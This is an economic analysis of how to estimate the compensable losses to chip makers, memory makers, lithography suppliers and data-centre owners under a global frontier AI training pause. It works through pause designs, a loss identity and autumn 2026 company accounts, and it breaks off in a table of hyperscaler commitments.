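# Estimating the compensable economic losses from a global frontier AI training pause

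## What a training pause would stop and which losses could be claimed

A frontier training pause is an agreed halt to training AI models more capable than the best existing ones, though people could still use existing models. No governments have agreed to one, but people in the industry have begun to talk about slowing down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask for a pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The companies that make and own AI computing equipment would lose money in a pause, and their home states might want them compensated.

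How much those states could ask for depends on what the pause stops and which losses count. A compensable loss is the part of an economic loss that a treaty, court or fund would accept as a claim, and it may be much smaller than the loss a company reports.

### From users to toolmakers

To train a model, developers use thousands of chips to run it on example data and adjust its internal numbers (the parameters) to improve its output, repeating this for weeks or months. Inference is running the trained model to answer users' requests. Both mostly use accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations. This overlap matters for compensation because a chip barred from training can often still run models for customers.

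Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps it takes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the computing behind top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years. Equipment makers have been supplying that growth.

Accelerators need data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so manufacturers package them with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Lithography tools print the circuit patterns on silicon wafers, and the most advanced use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). An EUV machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds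 It, Everyone Dies*.

Money enters at the other end, where users pay a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, either by subscription or by usage. The developer rents computing from a hyperscaler, a company that owns very large data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet or Meta. (Alphabet and Meta also train their own models.) The hyperscaler buys accelerators, mostly from Nvidia, and books the purchase as capital expenditure, or capex, the money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Nvidia designs its chips and pays the Taiwanese company TSMC to fabricate the processors and a few memory makers for the HBM. TSMC and the memory makers buy lithography tools, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only supplier of those used for EUV. Investors also put money in, because developers and hyperscalers buy equipment for the users they expect to have in later years.

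Very few companies operate at each step of the chip supply chain. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put TSMC's share of the market for the most advanced processors at around 90 percent and count two or three dominant makers of HBM. A handful of governments would therefore bring most of the claims. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty as a state, so the draft suggests a side arrangement like the one under which Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections. A compensation fund would probably need something similar.

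The further up the supply chain a company is, the more its sales depend on growth. If the world's data centers hold 100 accelerators, replace 20 worn-out ones each year and add another 30, chip makers sell 50 a year. A treaty that holds the total at 100 would cut those sales to 20, a fall of 60 percent, although the data centers would serve as many users as before. The chip factories can already make 50 a year, so they would need hardly any new lithography tools until the old ones wear out, and toolmakers could lose most of their AI business.

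### Three designs for a pause

**Design (a), the training-only pause,** stops frontier training and lets companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The core of the draft by Scher and colleagues is a pause of this kind. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, and it requires inspectors' approval for anything above 10²² FLOP. Owners keep their data centers and may run old models in them under inspection. The 10²⁴ limit is a little below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, so the draft would also stop companies from training some models no better than those already in use. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) sets its limit at models more powerful than GPT-4, with 10²⁵ FLOP as one of the tests. It would also have an international agency approve each deployment, which could delay some inference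 revenue.

A pause could stop AI companies from training models while letting them keep their revenue from customers. The clearest example is the simplest option in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for domestic rules from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It would require AI companies to use their computing power only for inference for outside customers, and to leave idle whatever they cannot use that way.

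All this assumes that inspectors can tell inference from training. AI Futures Project thinks that an international version without preparation might force each country to shut down the large majority of its accelerators for a time. The draft treaty also requires owners to power down hardware whenever inspectors cannot get enough assurance about its use. Owners earn nothing from hardware while it is off, so the design that is mildest on paper becomes expensive. Preparation, such as fitting chips with devices that permit only inference, would therefore reduce later claims.

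**Design (b), the growth cap,** adds a limit on how fast AI computing may expand. Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets the treaty's governing council, at first the United States and China, restrict the yearly production of AI chips to replacements and "modest expansion" for approved uses. The draft is stricter on toolmakers than on chip makers because chips wear out in a few years, while a factory can produce them for many. Sales of AI chips between member states have a presumption of approval, but sales of chip-making equipment need the consent of the whole council.

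The losses from a cap depend on how tight it is, and published proposals differ widely. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, limits computing production to fourfold growth a year, according to Peter McCluskey's review *Plan A by AI 2040*. Chip makers under that cap would still sell far more each year than the year before, so they could claim losses only if their sales would have grown even faster without it. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, a bill in the US Congress, is much stricter. It would prohibit new data centers and the expansion of existing ones until Congress passes safeguards, according to Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). It would also ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without safeguards of their own, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (*Sanders,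 Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Although the bill is US legislation, its export ban would affect much of the world market.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* proposes banning the construction of computing capacity and chip factories while letting capabilities rise slowly through better software, a policy between a growth cap and a full stop. Models would keep improving, so this is not strictly a training pause, but toolmakers would lose about as much as under a production stop.

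**Design (c), the production stop,** ends the manufacture of advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues mention it as a fallback in case inspectors cannot track new chips, but they prefer to avoid it because the world would lose whatever useful work those chips could have done. Existing chips might still run existing models. Factories would keep some income because TSMC's production processes also make smartphone chips, which inspectors can distinguish from accelerators.

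David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, goes further in the essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), proposing to get rid of the advanced chips and the factories as well. Krueger is also one of the few pause advocates to mention payment, suggesting government buyouts of the companies and buybacks of chips. Destruction would put losses at the upper end of any estimate, because owners would have nothing to rent out and probably nothing to sell. The draft treaty bars even the resale of parts from scrapped AI hardware unless the treaty's technical body allows it.

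### The loss identity

One sum can hold all three designs together:

**Net loss = lost margins of equipment sellers + fall in value of existing assets − extra inference earnings − resale value − sales recovered later**

Every term compares the pause with a baseline, which is the sales, spending and earnings expected without a pause. Nobody can observe the baseline, and a claimant has a strong incentive to choose an optimistic one.

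Forgone sales are the baseline sales that the pause prevents. A seller's lost margin is its forgone sales minus the costs it avoids by not making the goods. The fall in value of existing assets covers stranded assets, which are equipment or buildings that lose value because the pause forbids the use their owners bought them for. The identity counts this fall as if the assets had no new use, then subtracts what the equipment earns in its new use. The inference offset is the loss cancelled in this way when chips freed from training earn money from inference. Resale value applies only to equipment that the owner sells, because an owner cannot sell a chip and keep renting it out.

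Deferred sales are those that the pause delays but does not destroy. The identity starts from margins, so it deducts the margin on these sales, not their full price. The amount deferred depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organization would set conditions for raising the training limit in steps. Buyers who expect the limit to rise may only postpone their orders, or even stock up before it does. Scher and colleagues envision a halt that could last decades. An accelerator that a hyperscaler does not buy in the first year of such a halt would have worn out long before the end, so that sale is permanently lost.

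The terms also have opposing effects on prices. A training-only pause frees chips for inference, which would probably lower the price of inference and shrink the offset. A production stop makes the remaining chips scarcer, so their owners could charge more. The same treaty could therefore severely hurt a toolmaker's results for the year and improve a hyperscaler's.

### Why the same dollar turns up twice

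A hypothetical example shows how quickly claims inflate. A data-center owner plans to buy accelerators for $100. The chip maker would pay $30 of that to a memory maker and spend $10 on other things, leaving a margin of $60. The memory maker would spend $12 to fill its order, leaving a margin of $18. The owner also has older accelerators, which it values at $50 in its books because it expected to earn $50 by renting them to companies that train models. When a training-only pause begins, the owner cancels its order and writes the older accelerators down to zero.

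The figures in the companies' announcements add up to $330. The identity gives $54 if the old machines earn $35 from inference and half of the cancelled order is placed again after the pause.

| Item | Sum of announcements | Loss identity |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker's cancelled sale | $100 | $60 |
| Memory maker's cancelled sale | $30 | $18 |
| Owner's cancelled purchase | $100 | $0 |
| Write-down of old accelerators | $50 | $50 |
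| Lost training rent on the same accelerators | $50 | $0 |
| Extra inference earnings | not counted | −$35 |
| Resale value | not counted | $0 |
| Margin on orders that return | not counted | −$39 |
| **Total** | **$330** | **$54** |

The sales count only as lost margins because the sellers no longer bear the cost of making the goods. The cancelled purchase drops out of the total because the owner's capex and the chip maker's revenue are the same $100, which the owner still has. The write-down and the lost rent are a single loss, since the machines were worth $50 only because of the rent they would bring in. If the owner had expected $70 of rent from machines with a book value of $50, it could claim either amount, but not the combined $120.

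Two simplifications bias the result in opposite directions. The identity does not discount returning orders for delay, although at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, $39 of margin that arrives five years late is worth about $24. It also leaves out the profit that the owner hoped to make on the cancelled machines beyond their price, and the profit that developers hoped to make on models they never trained. Those profits could be very large, but any estimate of them rests on forecasts that no one can check.

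The identity nets gains against losses across the whole world, but claimants will not do this voluntarily. If inference had brought in $60 instead of $35, the data-center owner would have gained $10 from the pause and the world's net loss would be $29, but the two sellers would still have lost a combined $39. The Dutch government has little reason to claim less for ASML because Microsoft gained. Unless the treaty makes the winners pay in, states' claims can add up to more than the world's net loss.

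### What anyone should pay

People who agree on the calculation can still disagree about how much governments should pay. One view is that governments owe the companies their full lost profit, $54 in the example, because the companies broke no rule and the whole world benefits from the pause.

On a narrower view, companies should recover only their sunk investment, meaning what they spent in good faith under the old rules minus what the equipment can still earn, and not the profits they hoped for. This leaves the owner's $15, plus anything the sellers had already spent on plant that they can no longer use. The Takings Clause of the US Constitution requires compensation for property that the state seizes, which does not include chips that nobody has ordered yet. Scher and colleagues come near this narrower view when they note that the US government could take over chips under that clause.

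Under the third view, claimants would receive nothing, because no one acquires a right to carry on a dangerous activity, however much they have invested in it. Courts and tribunals have given each view some support, depending on the kind of claim.

Payments can also serve a different purpose. Krueger's buybacks might carry a large mark-up, mainly to persuade owners to surrender hidden chips rather than to compensate them fairly. Several treaty funds pay incremental cost, the extra cost a state bears by complying with the treaty. For a training pause, that would certainly include inspectors and the refitting of data centers. Negotiators would have to specify whether it also included a chip maker's lost margin, and a great deal of money would depend on the wording.

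## Company accounts: sales of accelerators, memory and lithography tools

A claim for lost margin starts from what a company sells now and how much it keeps from each sale. Nvidia, the South Korean memory maker SK hynix and ASML all reported record sales in autumn 2026, so a pause that began now would interrupt a boom. The table multiplies each company's latest quarterly figures by four to get an annual rate. That rate is too low if the companies keep growing as they have, and far too high if the boom ends.

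| Company | Sales in latest quarter | Annual rate | Margin | Part of sales that depends on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $463 billion | 74.8% gross | up to 93% |
| SK hynix | 104.6 trillion won ($79 billion) | 418 trillion won ($315 billion) | 80% operating | HBM alone: perhaps 20–33% |
| ASML | €11.7 billion | €47 billion | 57.5% gross | perhaps 25–50% |

The AI shares for SK hynix and ASML are rough estimates. Some of the margins are gross and others are operating. Gross margin is the share of sales left after production costs, while operating margin also deducts research, marketing and administration. Gross margin is usually the better guide to lost margin, because a chip maker that loses an order can stop buying parts for it but will go on paying most of its engineers.

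### Nvidia's sales

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data-center products accounted for $107.6 billion, or 93 percent, and the company's gross margin was 74.8 percent. At an annual rate, data-center sales were $430 billion, which would yield $322 billion of gross profit if these products earn the company-wide margin. Some of them are used for scientific computing, so at most 93 percent of revenue depends on AI.

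Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of the data-center products. Smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought the remaining $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing. The AI clouds' purchases are a less reliable baseline for estimating losses than the hyperscalers', because many of these clouds are young companies that buy chips to rent to a few AI developers, often with borrowed money. Anthropic alone has signed contracts with several cloud companies worth more than $180 billion for computing capacity up to 2028, according to 卜's article *AI需求仍在狂飙！英伟达最新披露* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. If a pause cut what Anthropic could pay, these companies would probably order fewer chips.

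Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, plus or minus 3 percent, with a gross margin of 71 to 72 percent, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. That quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so the rate over 52 weeks is $483 billion, rather than the $520 billion obtained by multiplying by four. Because the margin is lower, Nvidia would earn about the same gross profit per week as before, roughly $6.6 billion. Shilov (2026) notes in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia's costs are rising and that it has revised its pricing strategy for the next fiscal year.

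A claimant would prefer to use the longer forecast as the baseline. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, reports that Nvidia now expects revenue to grow by 75 percent in the fiscal year to January 2028, up from an earlier forecast of 70 percent. Sales in the current fiscal year should come to between $400 billion and $440 billion, assuming that first-quarter sales were between the $57.0 billion of the previous autumn and the $96.2 billion of the second quarter. Growth of 75 percent would take them to between $700 billion and $770 billion, which is $240 billion to $300 billion above the present annual rate. Nvidia's single announcement raising the forecast from 70 to 75 percent added more than $20 billion to the baseline.

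### Nvidia's suppliers and competitors

Nvidia's accounts also set an upper limit on its suppliers' claims. Its production costs, which cover the processors, HBM, packaging and assembly for the products it sold, were about $29 billion in the quarter, or $117 billion at an annual rate. At current sales, its suppliers together could therefore lose no more than $117 billion a year in margin on its orders. Adding Nvidia's own gross profit gives its annualized revenue of $463 billion, the most the whole chain could lose on its products. Separate claims that total more must count some losses twice or include sales to other customers.

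TSMC's share of those costs is for making and packaging Nvidia's processors. Nvidia says in *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners* that its newest systems use TSMC's 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer processes. TSMC could use some of that capacity to make phone and computer processors instead, probably at lower prices. The packaging lines that join processors to HBM would be harder to reuse.

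Two other American companies, AMD and Broadcom, would have claims of the same kind. AMD sells accelerators that compete with Nvidia's, and Broadcom helps hyperscalers such as Google design their own. Both also sell many chips unrelated to AI, so a claims body would need their accelerator sales rather than their total revenue. It would also have to account for substitution. If a growth cap limited the number of accelerators, Broadcom could lose a sale that Nvidia gained, and the two could not both claim for it.

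### How far to trust Nvidia's figures

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is investigating the accounting of Nvidia, which would probably be the largest claimant. The inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. Ma (2026), in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*, reports that Reuters could not find out exactly which accounting issues the SEC's staff are examining, and noted that many investigations close without action.

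Nvidia's reporting of sales by country has drawn public questions. In 2025 it switched from classifying sales by the customer's billing address to classifying them by the location of the customer's headquarters. Singapore then disappeared from the breakdown, although Nvidia does significant business there. US authorities have investigated one Singapore customer, Megaspeed, over suspected shipments of restricted chips to China. It is not publicly known whether the SEC's inquiry concerns any of this. The change does not affect Nvidia's total sales, but it could matter for a claim in two ways. A fund would have good reason to reject claims for lost sales that would have broken export law, and a treaty body cannot tell from the location of customers' headquarters which countries the chips are in.

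So far, no public finding gives a reason to change the $115.8 billion figure. A fund could check it against other companies' books, since hyperscalers record their purchases from Nvidia as capex and memory makers record what Nvidia pays them. Quarterly results are not fully audited, so annual accounts would be a better basis for payment.

Sales that Nvidia helps to finance may be a bigger problem than the SEC inquiry. Shilov reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers total $540 billion, of which $390 billion is for suppliers, leaving about $150 billion for customers. 卜 notes that Nvidia also owns stakes in 13 listed and 229 private companies, and that every large contract raises the question of whether chip suppliers fund their own customers. If a pause cancelled both a sale and the support Nvidia had promised the buyer, the money Nvidia saved should be deducted from its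 claim.

### HBM and other memory

SK hynix (2026) reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won for July to September 2026. The profit equals $62.8 billion (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*), or $251 billion at an annual rate, about four-fifths of Nvidia's $310 billion.

SK hynix's lost margin on a cancelled order could exceed its operating margin of 80 percent. This is because one of a memory maker's large costs is depreciation, the gradual loss in value of its machines, which it bears whether or not it makes any chips. With depreciation and similar charges added back, SK hynix's profit rises to 87.7 trillion won, or 84 percent of sales, according to 董's Wallstreetcn report on the company's earnings call, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*.

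SK hynix earns most of this money from ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers, and from NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, rather than from HBM. HBM is also made of DRAM, and the headline results do not separate it from the rest.

Nvidia's costs give a rough check on the HBM share. If Nvidia had spent its entire production cost of $29 billion on HBM from SK hynix, that would have made up 37 percent of SK hynix's sales, and half that spending would have made up 19 percent. Even half is a high estimate, because Nvidia must also pay TSMC and the assemblers, and it buys HBM from Samsung and Micron too. But other accelerator makers also buy HBM, and Nvidia may be stocking up for products it has not sold yet. A share of a fifth to a third seems reasonable, or $63 billion to $105 billion a year.

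HBM probably earns a lower margin than SK hynix's company-wide 80 percent. The company's managers said on the call that higher prices for HBM4, the newest generation, would considerably narrow the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM in 2027, which implies that ordinary DRAM is now more profitable than HBM. A claim calculated by multiplying HBM sales by the company-wide margin would therefore be too high.

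SK hynix also depends on AI for sales of products other than HBM. Its shipments of DDR5, the current standard server memory, rose by more than 40 percent in one quarter, and AI data centers need large amounts of flash storage. A training-only pause would affect these products less, because companies also need them for inference. Under a production stop, SK hynix would lose HBM sales first, since HBM has hardly any use without new accelerators, but it could sell server memory to other buyers.

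Samsung and Micron would also have to separate HBM from the rest of their business. This would be hardest for Samsung, whose group accounts also include phones, televisions and displays. The memory shortage raises prices for all three makers, so Samsung's and Micron's profits on ordinary memory are probably unusually high too, but a claim should not use SK hynix's margin in place of theirs.

### What a shortage does to a claim

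SK hynix's sales were 328 percent higher than in the same quarter of 2025, and its operating profit was 632 percent higher. Those growth rates imply sales of about 24 trillion won and an operating profit of 11 trillion won in the 2025 quarter. Most of the recent rise came from higher prices. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the company's DRAM shipments grew by about 10 percent, while the average price rose by nearly 30 percent.

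If SK hynix stopped all production for a year, its claim would be $251 billion at the current rate of profit and $34 billion at the 2025 rate. The company could argue for the larger figure because its managers expect the memory shortage to last until 2030 and have already agreed HBM prices and volumes for 2027 with its main customers. But they also plan to spend considerably more on factories and equipment in 2027, and new capacity has ended memory shortages before. Current profit, which grew sevenfold in a year, is weak evidence of what the company would earn in the third or fourth year of a pause.

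The pause itself could also end the memory shortage, and memory makers would then earn less on sales for non-AI uses too. Suppose a maker sells 100 units at a shortage price of $10 each, with avoidable costs of $2 each, and AI companies buy 20 of them. A pause ends those 20 purchases, the maker leaves the capacity idle, and the price of the other 80 units falls to $4.

| | Before the pause | After the pause |
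|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 100 | 80 |
| Profit per unit | $8 | $2 |
| Total profit | $800 | $160 |

The maker loses $640, of which only $160 is lost margin on the cancelled AI sales. The other $480 goes to the buyers of the remaining memory, who now pay $6 less per unit. The $480 cancels out in the world's net loss, though South Korea might still claim it. The buyers would include phone and computer makers, whose shipments SK hynix expects to fall because memory has become so expensive. A fund that paid for the price drop would compensate the memory maker for money those buyers had saved.

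### Lithography tools

ASML sold €11.7 billion of machines and services in the third quarter of 2026, with a gross margin of 57.5 percent and net income of €4.96 billion, according to *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026). ASML expects sales of €14.2 billion to €15.2 billion in the fourth quarter and €44 billion to €45 billion for the whole year. The full-year figure is the best starting point because each machine is expensive enough to make quarterly sales vary a lot. At the third-quarter margin, gross profit for the year would be about €26 billion.

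Servicing and upgrading machines that customers already own brought in €3.29 billion in the quarter, or 28 percent of sales, and new machines brought in the rest. Much of the service and upgrade revenue would continue even under a production stop, since factories would still make chips for phones and cars.

The AI share of the new machines is uncertain because a chip factory can use the same machine for accelerators and phone processors. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that customers were raising their equipment forecasts mainly because of expected investment in AI. That suggests AI explains most of the growth in demand, but it may explain much less of current sales. If one third to two thirds of the new machines serve AI, those machines would account for about a quarter to a half of ASML's total sales, or €11 billion to €21 billion a year, with a gross profit of €6 billion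 to €12 billion. Makers of other chip-making tools, such as Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan, would have similar claims.

ASML's loss would be only a few percent of Nvidia's, and would depend on when the pause began. ASML is considering raising its 2028 capacity by more than the 30 percent it had already discussed, which would require hiring staff and ordering parts well before it delivered the extra machines. A pause soon after that spending would leave it with larger sunk costs than a pause in early 2027.

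### Contracts, deposits and price bands

Some of these companies have contracts for future sales, which support a firmer claim for losses than forecasts do because customers have agreed to the figures. SK hynix has signed long-term supply agreements with 14 customers, including the largest cloud companies. Most of the agreements run for five years, and all 14 together cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The customers pay deposits, and prices can move only within an agreed range.

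Each of these terms would affect the size of a claim. Suppose an agreement covers 100 units a year at $6 to $10 each, and the maker avoids $2 of cost on every unit it does not make. If the customer cancels, the maker can prove at least $600 of lost sales and $400 of lost margin, even if the market price has fallen below $6. It cannot claim more than $10 a unit, even if the market price was $15 the day before the pause. If the maker keeps a $100 deposit, the minimum claim falls to $300, because the customer has already paid part of the loss.

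SK hynix's managers also say that their DRAM and HBM capacity is effectively sold out until 2029. 董 reports that this claim covers both signed agreements and quantities still under negotiation. The managers expect most of those talks to end in orders, but a claims body would be wise to count only the signed agreements.

Nvidia's supply commitments are money it has promised to pay its suppliers, not orders from customers. They rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter and to $390 billion in the next. The $390 billion equals more than three years of production costs at the current rate, so Nvidia is buying for a much larger business than it has now. The $279 billion was mainly for long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, according to 정 (2026), *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"*, a report by the Korean news agency Yonhap. The same dollars would therefore appear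 in the memory makers' claims as contracted sales.

Binding purchase contracts shift the loss between companies and countries, with little effect on the total. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for $100 and pays $25 to make it, including $15 for memory that costs the memory maker $3 to produce. If a pause cancels everything, Nvidia loses $75 and the memory maker loses $12, a total of $87. If Nvidia still has to pay for the memory, it loses $90, while the memory maker receives $15 without spending the $3 on production, so it ends up $3 better off than if it had delivered. The total is still $87, but the only company with a loss to claim is now Nvidia, in the United States. If the memory had already been made and nobody else wanted it, the $3 could not be saved and the total would be $90.

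Whether Nvidia would have to pay depends on the type of pause. Supply contracts often release both sides when a government order makes performance impossible. An order to stop production might well qualify. Buying memory would still be legal under a training-only pause, so customers who wanted to cancel would have a weaker case.

Some of the deals may not be in writing. *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a social-media post by Elon Musk, whose companies buy Nvidia's chips, saying that many of Nvidia's supply deals "were a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder, resigned as chief executive in November 2026. Musk's post is weak evidence, but a fund should ask to see the contracts before it relies on the $390 billion.

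Suppliers that build for one customer would have a good case for compensation even if it covered only sunk investment. Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of substrates (the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of a system), plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its present level. It expects production to begin in the second half of 2027 and to reach the planned capacity in the third quarter of 2028. If a pause began in mid-2028, the expansion would be nearly finished and might have no buyer.

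The weakest evidence is that some of ASML's customers have expressed interest in ordering machines for 2029 and 2030. They have not bought them, and Nordqvist points out that customers can still change their forecasts before delivery. Nvidia's expected growth of 75 percent is slightly stronger evidence because many of the parts are on order, but no customer is obliged to buy enough to achieve it.

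### Where the profits arise

On current profits, equipment sellers in the United States and South Korea would have by far the largest claims. Nvidia's operating profit is running at $310 billion a year, and AMD, Broadcom and Micron would add to the American total. SK hynix's is running at $251 billion, though only part of that comes from HBM, and Samsung would add to the Korean total. ASML's net income is about €20 billion a year. Taiwan's sellers include TSMC, Kinsus, the assembler Foxconn and several packaging companies. The $117 billion ceiling on Nvidia's orders covers all of the Taiwanese companies' margins on Nvidia products, as well as the memory makers' margins.

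The comparison between countries depends on the year chosen. At the profit rates of autumn 2025, the American company Nvidia would earn $144 billion a year, about four times the $34 billion that South Korea's SK hynix would earn. Nvidia now earns only about a quarter more than SK hynix. South Korea would therefore have a much stronger interest than the United States in a baseline taken from the boom.

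Governments would lose much less than companies would. Nvidia expects to pay 16 to 18 percent of its profit in tax this fiscal year, or roughly $50 billion at the current annual rate, some of it outside the United States. If a treaty compensated states for lost tax revenue but did not compensate shareholders, the claim for Nvidia would be about a sixth of its operating profit.

China's claim is the hardest to estimate. Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-center accelerators in China in its forecast for the next quarter, so its baseline for that quarter should not include any either. Chinese suppliers would lose those sales. Huawei, the best known, is owned by its employees, and its published accounts do not list accelerator sales separately. Cambricon, which designs chips, and SMIC, which manufactures them, are publicly traded and publish results, but SMIC makes many kinds of chips. State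 support and government purchases also make it hard to judge what these companies would earn in an open market. China could let inspectors see Huawei's books, or negotiators could agree on a fixed payment per accelerator. The fixed payment would be easier to verify but would require a reliable count of the chips.

### How many sales a pause would prevent

Suppliers' accounts show what customers bought, but not whether they use it to train new models or to run existing ones. Nvidia divides its data-center sales by type of customer, but the same hyperscaler may use its purchases for both training and running models.

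The shortage makes lost sales even harder to estimate. Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales until at least January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist*. SK hynix says customers want more than twice as much memory as it can deliver. Taken literally, this means that if SK hynix can make 100 units, a pause could cut demand from 200 to 120 and it would still sell all 100. It would lose money only if prices fell. Equipment makers might therefore have shorter waiting lists but lose hardly any sales during the first years of a training-only pause.

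The waiting lists may overstate demand, because a buyer who expects to receive half of an order has a reason to order twice as much and might cancel the extra as soon as supplies improve. Buyers are also choosing HBM stacks with fewer layers, according to SK hynix's managers, so that the limited supply of memory will go into more accelerators. If a pause made memory plentiful, those buyers might return to taller stacks, which would offset a little of the fall in demand.

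Because demand is so uncertain, Nvidia's accounts are consistent with a very wide range of losses. If other customers bought every accelerator that a training-only pause freed up, Nvidia would lose almost nothing at first. If a cap allowed only replacements and cut its data-center sales by 60 percent, as in the earlier example of 100 accelerators, it would lose about $193 billion a year in gross profit. If production stopped, it could lose the full $322 billion, plus whatever it still owed for parts it could no longer use.

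## Spending records: data centers built, under construction and on order

The chip makers' largest customers publish their spending every quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Much of that money is revenue to Nvidia and its suppliers, whose claims already cover it as forgone sales. The data center owners' claims concern what they could lose on facilities they have built, begun or promised to pay for.

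| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| **Total** | **$210 billion** | **$720–740 billion** |

Microsoft's quarterly figure comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), and the other figures come from Fitzgerald. Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's total, and its other businesses accounted for the rest.

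Other counts give higher totals because they include more companies. *Financing the AI Buildout*, by the Columbia University economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), adds Oracle to the same four companies and reports a projection of more than $800 billion for 2026, up from just over $400 billion in 2025. The research firm Gartner expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*).

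Leases can raise the total too. A finance lease works like a purchase paid for in installments, and some companies count it as capex. Amazon's figure for the quarter includes finance leases, for example, while its forecast for the year covers only cash spending. Rent under an ordinary lease never counts as capex. If a fund added all leases to capex, it would count many buildings twice, once when the landlord paid for construction and again when the tenant promised the rent.

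Chinese cloud companies publish less about their spending, and the amounts they do publish are much smaller. In February 2025 Alibaba pledged to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, roughly what Alphabet now spends in one quarter. Alibaba may be spending faster by now. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is another large buyer of computing power, is a private company and does not publish full accounts. A Chinese claim for data centers would therefore need figures that only the companies or the government could supply.

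### Working, unfinished and promised

An owner's possible loss depends on how far each project has got when the pause begins.

| Stage | Most the owner could lose | What reduces the loss |
|---|---|---|
| In service | The remaining value of the equipment and building | Inference earnings, resale |
| Under construction | The money spent so far, plus the cost of stopping | Finishing the site for another use |
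| On order | Cancellation fees or minimum payments | The supplier finding another buyer |

On September 30, 2026, Alphabet had $145.3 billion of assets not yet in service (the middle row), according to *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the companies' filings. That is more than Alphabet's capex for the first nine months of the year, $132.0 billion. These assets are mostly servers and data centers that Alphabet is still building or assembling. Depreciation starts only when an asset is ready for use, so Alphabet carries them at full cost.

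Reimbursing everything an owner has spent on an unfinished site would often be too generous. Suppose a data center will cost $100 and the owner has spent $60 when a training-only pause begins. If the finished site would still be worth $70 for inference, the owner should spend the remaining $40 and lose $30, since abandoning the site would lose the whole $60. If the finished site would be worth only $30, the owner should stop, because finishing it would cost another $40. A fund could pay the smaller of the two losses, whether or not the owner finishes the site. It would also need a cut-off date, since owners who expected compensation might rush to start projects while governments were still negotiating.

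### The $3 trillion of commitments

On October 30, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future leases, buildings, energy and equipment. This is the largest figure in circulation, and it covers money that has not yet been spent. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the breakdown of the total into $1.3 trillion of future leases and $1.9 trillion of other orders. A similar count in July, without Oracle, came to about $2.4 trillion.

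The filings that Sean summarizes account for about $2.3 trillion of Bloomberg's total. The last row below is the remainder, so it is approximate.

| Company | Purchase commitments | Leases not yet started | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
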